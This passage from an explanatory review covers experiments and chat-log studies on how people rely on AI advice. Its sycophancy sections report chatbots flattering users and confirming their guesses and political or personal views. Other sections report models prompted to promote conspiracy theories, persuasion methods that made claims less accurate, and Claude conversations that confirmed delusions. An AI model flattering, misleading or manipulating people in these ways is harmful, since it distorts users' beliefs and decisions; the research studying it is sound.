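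Their measure probably overstates the AI's influence, however, because it ignores the direction in which people change their estimates. The normalised weight of advice divides the distance a person's estimate moved by that distance plus the remaining gap between the new estimate and the advice. Suppose a pathologist first says 40%, ignores the AI's 60%, and two weeks later happens to say 35%. She has moved 5 points and is 25 points from the advice, so her score is 5 ÷ 30, or 0.17, when it should be zero or less. Hurried estimates are likely to vary more from one occasion to the next, which would raise the score even if nobody relied on the AI more.

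A regression that predicts people's final estimates from their first estimates and the AI's prediction avoids the problem with direction. It gives the AI a weight of 0.41 without time pressure and 0.48 with it. But it still treats an estimate from two weeks earlier as what the person would have said without help this time, so the same variation could affect it. If people do rely on the AI more when rushed, they may be right to, because their own estimates were worse under time pressure. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, a deadline did not make people follow the chatbot more.

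A laboratory often needs to know only whether a sample contains enough tumour cells for a genetic test, and the researchers used a threshold of 25%. On 67 occasions, someone moved their estimate from one side of the threshold to the other to agree with the AI. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one in 38, even though the AI made people's percentage estimates more accurate.

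Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 cases by all 560 assisted estimates and report an automation bias rate of 7%. That denominator includes every case in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, which lowers the rate. But the AI may not have caused all 38 cases, since somebody who first said 27% might have said 23% two weeks later without it. A group that made both estimates without AI would have shown how often people change their estimates anyway.

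More experienced participants relied on the AI less. People who were more confident in an estimate they made with the AI's help had usually moved further towards its prediction. This could mean that agreeing with the AI reassured them, or that they followed it because they were confident in it.

Experts therefore rely on AI both too much and too little. Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the radiology experiment, told Radiology Today that radiologists sometimes defer too much to an AI and sometimes discount valid findings. On average, the radiologists adjusted their judgments too little and still took their time. If ready answers simply replaced people's thinking, they would mostly have adjusted too much. They had difficulty working out what the AI's prediction added to what they already knew.

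### Chatbots that confirm what people already think

CheXpert at least made its predictions without knowing the radiologist's opinion, but people often tell a chatbot what they think before it answers. Many chatbots are sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with users and flatter them. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) show that sycophancy can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly from what they see.

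A puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960 illustrates their argument. A man sees the numbers 2-4-6 and has to work out the rule behind them. He thinks "even numbers going up by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely, and he tells a chatbot his first guess. The chatbot offers 8-10-12 as another example. Both rules allow this sequence, but the narrower rule allows far fewer sequences, so a random example from it is more likely to be 8-10-12. If the sequence is ten times as likely under that rule, his odds in favor of the rule rise from 1:1 to 10:1. After a second similar example they are 100:1, and he is 99% sure.

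The man's arithmetic is correct, but he wrongly assumes that the examples were drawn at random from the true rule. The chatbot chose them to fit his guess and would have offered the same ones if the true rule had been "any even numbers", so they gave him no evidence that his guess was right. Examples drawn at random would soon have included something like 14-2-8, which rules out his guess.

Batista and Griffiths prove that across many such people, the average belief in each rule stays the same, assuming that people voice a guess roughly in proportion to how strongly they believe it. If a fifth of the group's belief was in the right rule at the start, a fifth still is at the end. But each person who sticks with a guess becomes increasingly certain of it. The group therefore becomes more confident without getting closer to the truth, even though nobody in it is lazy or wants their own guess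 to be right.

To test this on people, the researchers gave 557 participants the puzzle with GPT-5.1 as their guide. The true rule was "all three numbers must be even". Participants started with the sequence 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, they gave their best guess at the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. Instructions to the chatbot determined what kind of sequence they saw next.

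| Chatbot's behaviour | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Examples that broke the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Told to be enthusiastic and agreeable | 11.8% | – |
| Examples that fitted the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses, and people who saw random examples found the rule five times as often. Batista and Griffiths had expected confirming and disconfirming examples to produce different results, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance (p = 0.143). That may be because a disconfirming example only has to contradict the current guess. The sequence 2-8-14 rules out "going up by two", but the person can then switch to "even numbers going up" and still be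 wrong. Random numbers usually aren't in ascending order, so they rule out both guesses.

People who saw random examples were also the most likely to quit. About 16% of them gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those who saw confirming examples. This dropout could distort the confidence figures, but it can't explain the gap in how many people discovered the rule. Even if a fifth of the random group had quit and none of those who quit would have found the rule, the group's discovery rate would still be about 24%.

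Seeing contrary evidence didn't make people well calibrated. Batista and Griffiths's reported averages imply that the few people who found the rule after seeing disconfirming examples lost around 50 points of confidence, far more than those who didn't find it. They had switched to the correct answer but had little chance to test it. Their increased doubt wasn't a sign of better judgment, and not every "I don't know" should count as a success either.

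The number-sequence task is also very different from the hours-long conversations in which some users have come to believe they made great discoveries. Researchers study those conversations mainly through chat logs. And the experiment doesn't show why the ordinary chatbot chose examples that confirmed people's guesses. It may have learned to please people, or taken their guesses as requests for an illustration.

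### Agreement about politics and personal conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested how agreeable chatbots affect people's political opinions, in three experiments with 3,285 people. Participants had short conversations about gun control, abortion, immigration or healthcare. Some talked to a chatbot that agreed with them and others to one that challenged them. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs, as Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. Agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and chatbots that challenged people did the opposite.

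In the third experiment, some chatbots gave facts on one side of the issue, while others only validated or disputed what the person said. The one-sided facts drove the change in attitudes, and the validation mostly made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits Batista and Griffiths' account, in which people become surer because they treat selected evidence as if it were a fair sample. Participants' ratings also fit this account, since they saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. People seem to notice that evidence has been selected mainly when it goes against their views.

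It is harder to judge whether their beliefs got worse, because questions about gun control have no agreed correct answers. A chatbot told to disagree also selects its evidence, and a person who becomes less certain after hearing only the other side hasn't necessarily reasoned any better.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how people judge their own behaviour. They first collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where readers had voted that the writer was. Eleven models from the generation of GPT-4o and Llama 3 sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, people imagined being the writer of such a post and read a reply that either endorsed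 or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their actions.

| | First imagined conflict experiment | Second imagined conflict experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of endorsement on feeling in the right (7-point scale) | +2.0 | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| Effect on willingness to repair the relationship (7-point scale) | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |

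People also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. Half of those whose AI had endorsed them apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those whose AI had criticised them. The effects were smallest when the conflict was real, perhaps because people knew much more about it than the AI did.

Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because they found that people took "neutral" replies as mild approval, so their results can't show whether endorsement made people more stubborn or criticism made them humbler. The control group in Rathje's experiments suggests that both can happen. Cheng and colleagues also didn't establish who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some of the people who became more convinced they were right may have been correct. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of harm in this respect, because readers had reached a clear verdict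 on them.

In the second experiment, the researchers told some people that a reply came from another person and others that the same reply came from an AI. People trusted the supposed AI less and rated its reply as lower in quality, but the reply changed their judgments just as much. Someone who says she is skeptical of a chatbot's opinion may therefore be swayed by it as much as anyone else.

### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

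Chatbots can also move people towards the truth. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence tailored to their version of it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. It occurred even among people whose belief was deeply entrenched, and it extended to conspiracy theories that the conversation didn't cover. The team has since posted a correction archive for the data, and the archive's description gives the same results.

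A 20% fall takes someone from, say, 80 out of 100 to 64. If the chatbot's position counts as zero, that is a weight of advice of only about 0.2, so these people did not simply defer to the chatbot. Where the theory was plainly false, they should have moved much further.

The finding has held up in later work, though much of that work comes from the same researchers. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, a team that includes all three original authors, report in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* that the method also works on beliefs with a long history and close ties to religious and ethnic identity.

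The chatbot's reasons may have changed people's minds, or people may have deferred to a machine that seemed to know everything. *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people, compared eight versions of the conversation that varied its key features. The effect persisted through most of the changes, so it probably doesn't depend on one quirk of the original set-up. Two results from research on sycophancy address the question more directly. Cheng and colleagues found that a reply moved people equally whether they thought a human or an AI had written it, which is hard to explain if people were deferring to the AI's special authority. In Rathje's third experiment, facts changed attitudes more than validation did. Both results suggest that people respond to what a chatbot tells them and not just to their impression of it.

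But changing your mind in response to reasons is only good if the reasons are good. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that when researchers instructed leading models to argue for conspiracy theories instead of against them, people's belief in the theories rose. On average, the models were no better at reducing belief than at increasing it. So the fall in belief in the original experiment doesn't show that people could tell sound arguments from misleading ones, since it may have happened only because the researchers had asked the model for sound arguments.

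Arguing against a conspiracy theory did have some advantages over promoting one. Those conversations were more likely to change someone's belief by a very large amount, and they had about three times as much effect on what people were willing to write and post on social media. The model sometimes refused to promote the theory, but the threefold difference held even when the researchers counted only conversations in which it followed its instructions.

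AI models can become more persuasive and less accurate even when nobody intends to deceive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on political issues with nearly 77,000 people. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive worked largely by getting them to include more information in their arguments, but these methods also made the models' claims less accurate. A person who sensibly gives more weight to an argument that contains many factual claims will be misled if some of them are wrong and she has no time to check them.

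Correcting a belief is also different from improving someone's judgment, and participants in Rani and colleagues' news experiment got no better at judging new items. Participants in the conspiracy experiments may have learned something more general, since their belief in other conspiracy theories also fell. But they may equally have become a little more sceptical about everything, including true claims.

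### When a belief depends on the AI

*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes a risk it calls belief offloading, which means using an outside resource, deliberately or not, to form, maintain or revise a belief. The paper distinguishes this from delegation, in which a person has an AI collect the arguments for and against a policy but makes up her own mind. A person who offloads believes the policy is right mainly because the AI endorsed it, or keeps believing it because the AI keeps agreeing.

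They set three conditions:

- *Dependence.* The AI's output is a real cause of the person's belief, and not just a reminder of something she already thought.
- *Commitment.* She reasons from the belief or acts on it.
- *Persistence.* The belief lasts beyond the conversation and goes on guiding what she thinks and does.

Guingrich and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a chatbot to help word a message to a partner. The chatbot drafts it, which is ordinary cognitive offloading, but also says that the partner's behaviour was inconsiderate. The user comes to believe that the partner doesn't respect them and starts an argument. The user bases later decisions about the relationship on the same belief, which may also lead to new beliefs about the partner's character. The researchers call this spread a cascade and expect it to go furthest when many other beliefs are tied to the original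 one.

The paper contains no data, and its three conditions are too broad to pick out the cases it warns about. A person meets all three if they abandon a conspiracy theory after carefully weighing an AI's evidence, behave differently, and still reject the theory two months later. So does a student who learns from a chatbot how vaccines work. The worry about offloading is that people believe something because the AI endorsed it, and none of the conditions tests for that. The paper also says that all three conditions are necessary, but then allows that the first two may be enough. Researchers would have to choose between these definitions, because a single-session experiment can measure only the first two conditions.

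A proper test would record people's beliefs, then give the AI's view to only some of the people, chosen at random. The difference between the groups would measure how much people's beliefs depend on the AI. A choice with something at stake, such as where to donate money, would show how committed people are to their beliefs, and a second session some weeks later, without the AI, would show whether any change lasts. Questions about related subjects that never came up in the conversation would show whether the change spreads to other beliefs. Much of this is practical, since the conspiracy experiments already include a follow-up and questions about other beliefs.

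It is harder to find out why people hold the belief. Asking them for their reasons would help, but someone can repeat an argument that had no influence on her. A better method would be to cast doubt on one possible reason at a time. At the second session, the researchers could tell some people that the AI had argued for a side picked at random, and tell others that one of the main facts it gave them was false. People in the first group should change their minds if they had relied on the AI's endorsement, and people in the second if they had relied on the fact. Everyone would need to have checked the facts for themselves during the first session. Otherwise, learning that the AI was unreliable would also give people who had relied on the facts a good reason to doubt them.

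The researchers who had models promote conspiracy theories found that they could reverse the effect by correcting people afterwards. This is reassuring about the harm to participants, but it doesn't show that people understood the correction. They would also have returned to the truth if they tended to believe whichever chatbot they had talked to last.

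## Experiments on when and how the answer is given

An experiment that compares people with and without an AI changes several things at once. The AI supplies facts, saves typing and corrects mistakes, and it also gives people an answer before they have thought about the question. To isolate the effect of having an answer ready, researchers can give everyone the same AI and change only when it becomes available or what form its help takes. If people reason better when the answer comes later, getting it early must have been part of the problem.

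### The same chatbot, early or late

In the essay experiment by Zhi and colleagues, 393 people played city councillors. They had to decide whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water contamination it had caused, in exchange for the city dropping its lawsuits. They had seven documents, including a leaked estimate of the cleanup costs, a campaign group's pamphlet and an irrelevant interview with the company's founder. About half had 10 minutes to read the documents and write an essay explaining their decision, and the rest had 30. A chatbot based on GPT-4o that had been given all the documents was available for the first third of the time, the last third, throughout or never.

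Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each comment on whether a source was trustworthy. They lost a point for each fabrication, repetition or writing error. An AI graded the essays, and its judgements of whether an essay contained a given argument matched those of one of the researchers about 95% of the time. The recall score is the number of documents, out of seven, whose main idea people could summarise afterwards. The one-sidedness score is the difference between the number of arguments for and against the offer, so a lower score means a more balanced essay.

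| | Early | Throughout | Late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay score, 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| Essay score, 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |
| Recall, 10 minutes | 1.96 | 1.85 | 1.94 | 2.11 |
| Recall, 30 minutes | 2.23 | 2.03 | 2.56 | 2.99 |
| One-sidedness, 10 minutes | 3.13 | 2.63 | 2.03 | 2.49 |
| One-sidedness, 30 minutes | 3.79 | 3.34 | 3.42 | 4.41 |

The best time to have the chatbot depended on how much time people had (p < 0.001 for the interaction). With 10 minutes, people who had it early or throughout wrote significantly better essays than people who got it late, but not significantly better than people who never had it. With 30 minutes, the order reversed, but no two groups' essay scores differed significantly. Zhi and colleagues write in their abstract that access from the start "impaired" performance when people had enough time, a stronger claim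 than these comparisons support.

The cleanest test of cause compares early and late access among people given 30 minutes. Both groups had 10 minutes with the chatbot and 20 without it, so only the order differed. The late-access group scored 1.26 points higher, but this is only a trend. Pooling the two groups that started with the chatbot and comparing them with the two that started alone gives a gap of about 1.2 points, nearly three times its standard error. That is fairly strong evidence, though this comparison was chosen after seeing the results, and the planned tests compared single pairs of groups.

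Extra time helped people less if they started with the chatbot. Having 30 minutes instead of 10 added 3.0 points for people who never had the chatbot and 3.9 for those who got it late, but only 1.2 for those who had it throughout and 0.7 for those who had it early. The 0.7 could easily be chance. With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout also went back to the documents less, opening 2.4 on average while writing, compared with 3.6 for people who never had it.

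With the extra time, people who started alone also came up with about two more arguments of their own, while those who started with the chatbot came up with almost no more. But an argument counted as a person's own only if it did not appear in the chatbot's replies. People with constant access saw nearly seven valid arguments in those replies, so an argument they thought of themselves was more likely to match one and not be counted. This could not happen to people who never used the chatbot.

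They may have stopped thinking once they had something good enough to hand in, since the pay was the same whatever they wrote. Zhi and colleagues suggest instead that the chatbot's first summary acted as an anchor, limiting which documents and ideas people went on to consider. If so, the summary narrowed people's thinking but did not necessarily reduce it. Few people copied text directly, and many with early access used the chatbot only to summarise or clarify the documents, so even modest help at the start may have this effect.

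With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout remembered about one document fewer than people who never had it, and they were worse at judging which sources to trust (34% correct, compared with 44%). Both differences were statistically significant. People with early access also remembered less, but this was a trend that did not reach significance, and late access did not differ significantly from no access. With 10 minutes, people in every group remembered little.

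The one clear advantage of late access over no access was that people given 30 minutes wrote less one-sided essays. Constant access also lowered the one-sidedness score significantly, but those essays contained fewer arguments, which limits the possible gap between the two sides. Counting only arguments for the side the writer favoured less avoids this problem. Assuming every argument was either for or against, essays averaged 0.9 arguments for the less favoured side with late access, 0.5 with constant access and 0.4 with early access or none.

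Many of these extra arguments came from the chatbot. Eight people in the late group had argued only against the offer. In the last 10 minutes, they added an average of 2.2 arguments for it that also appeared in the chatbot's replies. One of them asked the chatbot whether to accept the offer, then closely followed its wording in a new sentence about financial relief and a clear end to the dispute. The essay became more balanced, but we can't tell whether the writer weighed the new points or only listed them.

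The experiment provides little evidence about appropriate reliance because the chatbot was accurate. The researchers found no case in their testing where it misrepresented a document. Testing whether people who think first also get better at rejecting wrong answers would require an AI that makes mistakes.

### Making people answer first, or wait

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known experiment of this kind from before ChatGPT. The researchers showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to choose their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to request the AI's help. The researchers call these three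 designs cognitive forcing functions, meaning features that make people think through a decision before making it.

| Finding the high-carbohydrate ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, showing its suggestion at once lowered people's accuracy by 41 points, and the forcing designs recovered 19 of those points. The AI and its mistakes were the same, so slightly less than half of the loss came from how people received the suggestion. The rest remained even when they had thought about the question first. Requiring a first answer worked about as well as the other two designs, with no significant differences among them.

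Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the forcing designs also led people to miss some answers when the AI was right. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, we can infer from the table that when it was right, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate suggestions and 67% with forcing. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that forcing made people rely less on correct predictions.

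Scores rose by 19 points when the AI was wrong and fell by 5 when it was right, which suggests that people had become better at telling good advice from bad, rather than just trusting the AI less. On these figures, forcing people to think first raises the average score only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. This threshold is rough, since a small change in the overall scores would move it a lot. Still, forcing people to think before every answer from a highly accurate AI would probably make their results slightly worse as well as slower.

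*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports less encouraging results from a later experiment, in which 400 people answered questions from a law-school admission test and estimated numbers from images. Everyone answered alone first, then saw a language model's advice with a disclaimer, with uncertain parts highlighted, or with the answer left implicit. These changes made people follow wrong advice less often but generally didn't improve appropriate reliance. In some cases, people became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting the advice. Because everyone answered alone first, the experiment doesn't test the effect of requiring a first answer. But it suggests that people who answer first and then see a warning can become warier of advice without getting better at judging it.

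In the study by Buçinca and colleagues, people rated the forcing designs as more complex than the other AI designs (2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64). Their wish to use the system often was nearly the same for both (3.62 compared with 3.78, a difference that could be chance), and they preferred both to having no AI. The study is often cited for showing that people dislike the designs that help them most, but these group averages suggest a milder reaction.

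The stronger evidence for a trade-off is that people who did best when the AI was wrong also trusted and liked the system less. Some of this correlation would appear even if people didn't mind the forcing, because anyone who catches an AI making mistakes has good reason to trust it less.

The researchers also compared people who enjoy effortful thinking with those who enjoy it less. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers, including the best replacement, from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy thinking. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. On the easier task of finding the ingredient to replace, both groups improved by similar amounts (from 8% to 29%, and from 9% to 26%). Forcing may therefore widen the gap between the groups mainly where people need skill as well as a reason to stop and think. Oddly, only the people who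 enjoy thinking liked the forcing designs less than immediate suggestions.

### Questions and partial answers

An AI can also withhold part of its answer or ask a question instead. The tutor in the Turkish schools, for example, gave hints. *Is That Clear?* (2026) distinguishes questions that prompt people to reason from clarifying questions, which an AI asks to find out what the user wants. It cites evidence that the first kind makes people better at spotting flawed claims. This improvement is closer to appropriate reliance than agreeing with the AI less often.

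The type of question matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task and the draft it produced. Before judging the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third did both. A control group got no questions.

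Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental load. Asking both these and what-if questions may have been useless or even harmful. Users thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a company choosing between these designs by asking its users would probably pick the wrong one. But the main result is about overreliance, which would also fall if the questions made people suspicious of good drafts.

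Revising can take longer when an AI asks questions instead of giving direct help. In *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing* (2026), people wrote maths problems and revised them with an AI that either showed them how to improve the problem or asked them questions about it. Revising took about twice as long with questions (margin of error 1.3 to 3.3 times). People rated the direct help as more practical, but did not report a significantly heavier workload with questions. In a seven-person pilot of a writing assistant, *Critical Inker* (2026), one participant said that the AI had asked something the essay went on to answer, but that arguing with the AI had still helped to develop the point.

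Partial explanations are a middle course in which the AI at first withholds its decision and shows only information relevant to it. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that this information still explains only the AI's own choice, so it gives people little help in assessing the alternatives. Some newer designs use contrasting explanations, which describe why the AI preferred one option to another plausible one. According to Ghosh and colleagues, both partial and contrasting explanations have reduced overreliance, and in some cases they also helped people learn without lowering their immediate accuracy. The learning is encouraging, but the unchanged accuracy is weaker evidence, because the forcing designs in the meal experiment also left overall accuracy unchanged even though they led people to lose some correct answers.

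### An AI that sometimes declines to advise

When an AI doesn't answer some questions, people have to use their own judgment on those, and they might also treat its advice on other questions differently. Wolczynski and colleagues tested the second possibility in their experiment on personal finance. They told some participants that the AI would give advice only when its input would be useful, and it replied "No advice available" to two of the first six decisions. The other participants received advice every time. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions.

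| Advice accepted on the last two decisions | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated themselves financially expert | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect differed significantly between self-rated experts and everyone else (p = 0.016), but the small fall among everyone else could be due to chance. People's self-rated expertise predicted how they would respond, but their actual accuracy did not.

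Among the experts, declining to advise seems to have prevented a fall in acceptance of the AI's advice rather than raised acceptance above its starting level. When their first answer was wrong, experts whose AI sometimes declined took its advice 60.6% of the time before it first declined and 67.2% afterwards. Among experts whose AI always advised, the rate fell from 56.7% to 41.4%. These figures come from only 182 decisions, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

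Wolczynski and colleagues conclude that experts tire of reconciling the AI's advice with their own views, and that they are spared some of this effort when the AI sometimes gives no advice. The experts did report less mental burden, by half a point on a five-point scale. But the researchers estimate that the reduced burden raised acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, out of a total difference of about 15, which leaves most of the effect unexplained.

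The control group may also have found its AI more irritating. In cases where the other group got no advice, the control group's AI recommended the second of two good options, even to people who had already chosen a good one. The researchers found no sign that experts whose choices differed from the AI's recommendations more often later accepted less advice, which makes irritation a less likely explanation.

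Accepting more advice was an improvement here because the advice was always sound. The increase among experts was clearest when their first answer was wrong, although even that result was borderline (p = 0.055). An exploratory analysis also found that their final answers were more often right. But the experiment can't show whether they would have rejected bad advice, and experts who are more open to an AI's suggestions may also accept more of its mistakes.

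The AI also declined at random, whereas a real system would mostly decline when it was unsure. Users could then infer from a refusal that the system was unsure, and its remaining answers would be more accurate. Users might also conclude that any answer it did give must be right. The experiment didn't measure how hard people thought about the two decisions where they had no advice, so it doesn't show whether declining restores deliberation.

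### Will people put up with it?

All these experiments assign people to a design, but outside the laboratory, people who want a quick answer can switch the questions off or use another chatbot. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance* treats forcing as a burden on the user. A 30-second wait removes much of the time a person would save by deferring to the AI, but someone who can get the same answer instantly elsewhere can avoid the wait.

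Students who are free to choose how they use AI seem to turn to it for answers more often over time. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) tracked how often learners took an answer from the AI before making a real attempt. In a game theory course, about a third did so on the first problem and more than 80% on the last. Harder problems or tiredness may explain some of this rise.

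In *Beyond Access* (2026), students who used a chatbot freely for statistics practice asked for help with the process instead of the answer in 22% of cases. Students who received guidance on how to use it did so in 100% of cases. The guided students also wrote nearly twice as much to the chatbot, so they accepted the extra work when a course expected it. *AI is changing how students learn — or avoid learning* (Medzerian, 2025) reports a similar finding from a University of Southern California study, in which most college students used AI as a shortcut unless their professors steered them away from it.

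There is less evidence about learning modes in everyday products. OpenAI's Study Mode, which asks questions and gives hints, began as an option that users had to turn on. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) noted that nobody had yet systematically evaluated such modes in live classes. In hands-on tests, *TeachLM* (2025) found that Study Mode still gave away answers with little prompting.

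The use of one university course assistant suggests how much defaults matter. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) reports that 54% of conversations took place in a homework mode designed to avoid giving direct answers. This may not reflect students' preference, because the software detected homework questions asked elsewhere and prompted students to switch. Students used the practice mode less, and the software did not prompt them to try it.

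OpenAI has since made some of this friction a default for younger users. In August 2026, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* announced that accounts OpenAI identifies as belonging to under-18s would move automatically to a version built around learning. TechRadar's *ChatGPT refusing to do teenagers’ homework is exactly how AI should behave* says this version is supposed to recognise requests to do homework and steer the student towards working it out, and predicts that this will annoy teenagers. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that Study Mode can also run on a timer.

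By October, OpenAI was reporting that teenagers with this version were sending more messages about education and using Study Mode. But 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of Reuters' coverage, gives no figure for how many use Study Mode. More messages about education could mean more studying or more attempts to get homework done. OpenAI could learn much more by making Study Mode the default for a random sample of adult accounts, then counting how many people turn it off or start using ChatGPT less.

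## Evidence from everyday use: chat logs, workplaces and surveys

Companies, schools and hospitals hold records of how people use AI when no researcher has set the task. These records cover many more people than the experiments do, and often longer periods, but they lack a comparison group randomly assigned to work without AI. A chat log also shows only what someone typed and what the AI replied, not what they had already thought about, what they checked elsewhere or what they would have decided without asking.

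### Decisions people hand to a chatbot

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. They call these outcomes disempowerment, and they mostly rated the potential for it because it is rarely clear from a transcript what someone values.

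To protect privacy, AI models rather than people read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each type of distortion.

| Type | What a severe case looks like | Share rated severe | Share with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
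| Value judgment distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the AI | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

The last column counts conversations, both moderate and severe, in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief or regretted an action. For example, some people sent a message the AI had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because most people who regret following a chatbot's advice have no reason to go back and say so.

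The figures for severe cases are less certain than they look. More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a classifier that always answered "mild" would meet that standard for every conversation except the severe ones. Severe cases are also so rare that even a low error rate could distort the figures. If Opus wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe for reality distortion, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The first screening also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, which could make the figures too low. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the results as precise.

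Errors of this size would not erase the differences between subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type of distortion, as did about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. In software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations, the rate was below 1%.

Reality distortion has little to do with crowding out, since the rating depends mainly on what the AI does. A man who believes his neighbours are spying on him may think about it constantly, and the chatbot's agreement may make him think about it more. Action distortion is closer to crowding out, because it describes someone who asks "what should I do?" and takes the answer. Counting moderate cases, it was also the most common type, with about 13,000 conversations, just under 1% of the sample. Typically, people asked for a complete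 message to a partner or relative and appeared to send it unchanged. But a woman who asks for the wording of a breakup message may have spent weeks deciding to send it, and then the chatbot has replaced only the writing.

Users rarely pushed back in these conversations, partly because of how the researchers selected the conversations. A user who argued with the AI's verdicts would be less likely to get a moderate or severe rating for handing over her judgment.

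### Changes over time and users' ratings

Sharma and colleagues also rated more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate and severe cases became more common over the year, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

People may have been handing more decisions to the chatbot, but the researchers list several other possible explanations. As the models improved, users had fewer technical failures to complain about, so personal conversations may have become a larger share of the conversations they rated. People may also have become more willing to tell a chatbot about their troubles. A shift towards riskier subjects can't explain the whole rise, because the rates also rose within those subjects. New Claude models came out at about the same time, but the increase was spread over several months, so they are unlikely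 to be the only cause.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, whichever of the three types was involved. Approval fell well below average when there were signs that someone had acted against their own values, but stayed above average when there were signs that someone had adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Approval is therefore a poor guide to whether a conversation has misled someone, which matters if companies train their models on these ratings. But the ratings can't show that people preferred the distorting replies, because nobody saw an alternative.

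### How often people question the answer

Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) measured more ordinary behaviour in 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from one week in January 2026, each with several exchanges. An AI model recorded which of 11 behaviours appeared in each conversation. Users questioned the AI's reasoning in 15.8% of conversations, pointed out that it might be missing context in 20.3%, and checked a fact in 8.7%.

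We can't tell whether these figures are too low, because questioning an answer is useful mainly when something is wrong with it, and the index doesn't record how often the AI was wrong. Users may have caught most of the failures if the AI's reasoning failed in a fifth of the conversations, but they missed most of them if it failed in nearly all.

People questioned the AI less when it produced something that looked finished, such as a document or a working program. They challenged its reasoning in 13.0% of these conversations, compared with 16.2% of the others, and checked facts in 5.5%, compared with 9.2%. They also gave the AI more detailed instructions, so they weren't simply making less effort. Anthropic suggests that people may assume polished work doesn't need checking. It adds that they may also test a program by running it, which wouldn't show up in the chat.

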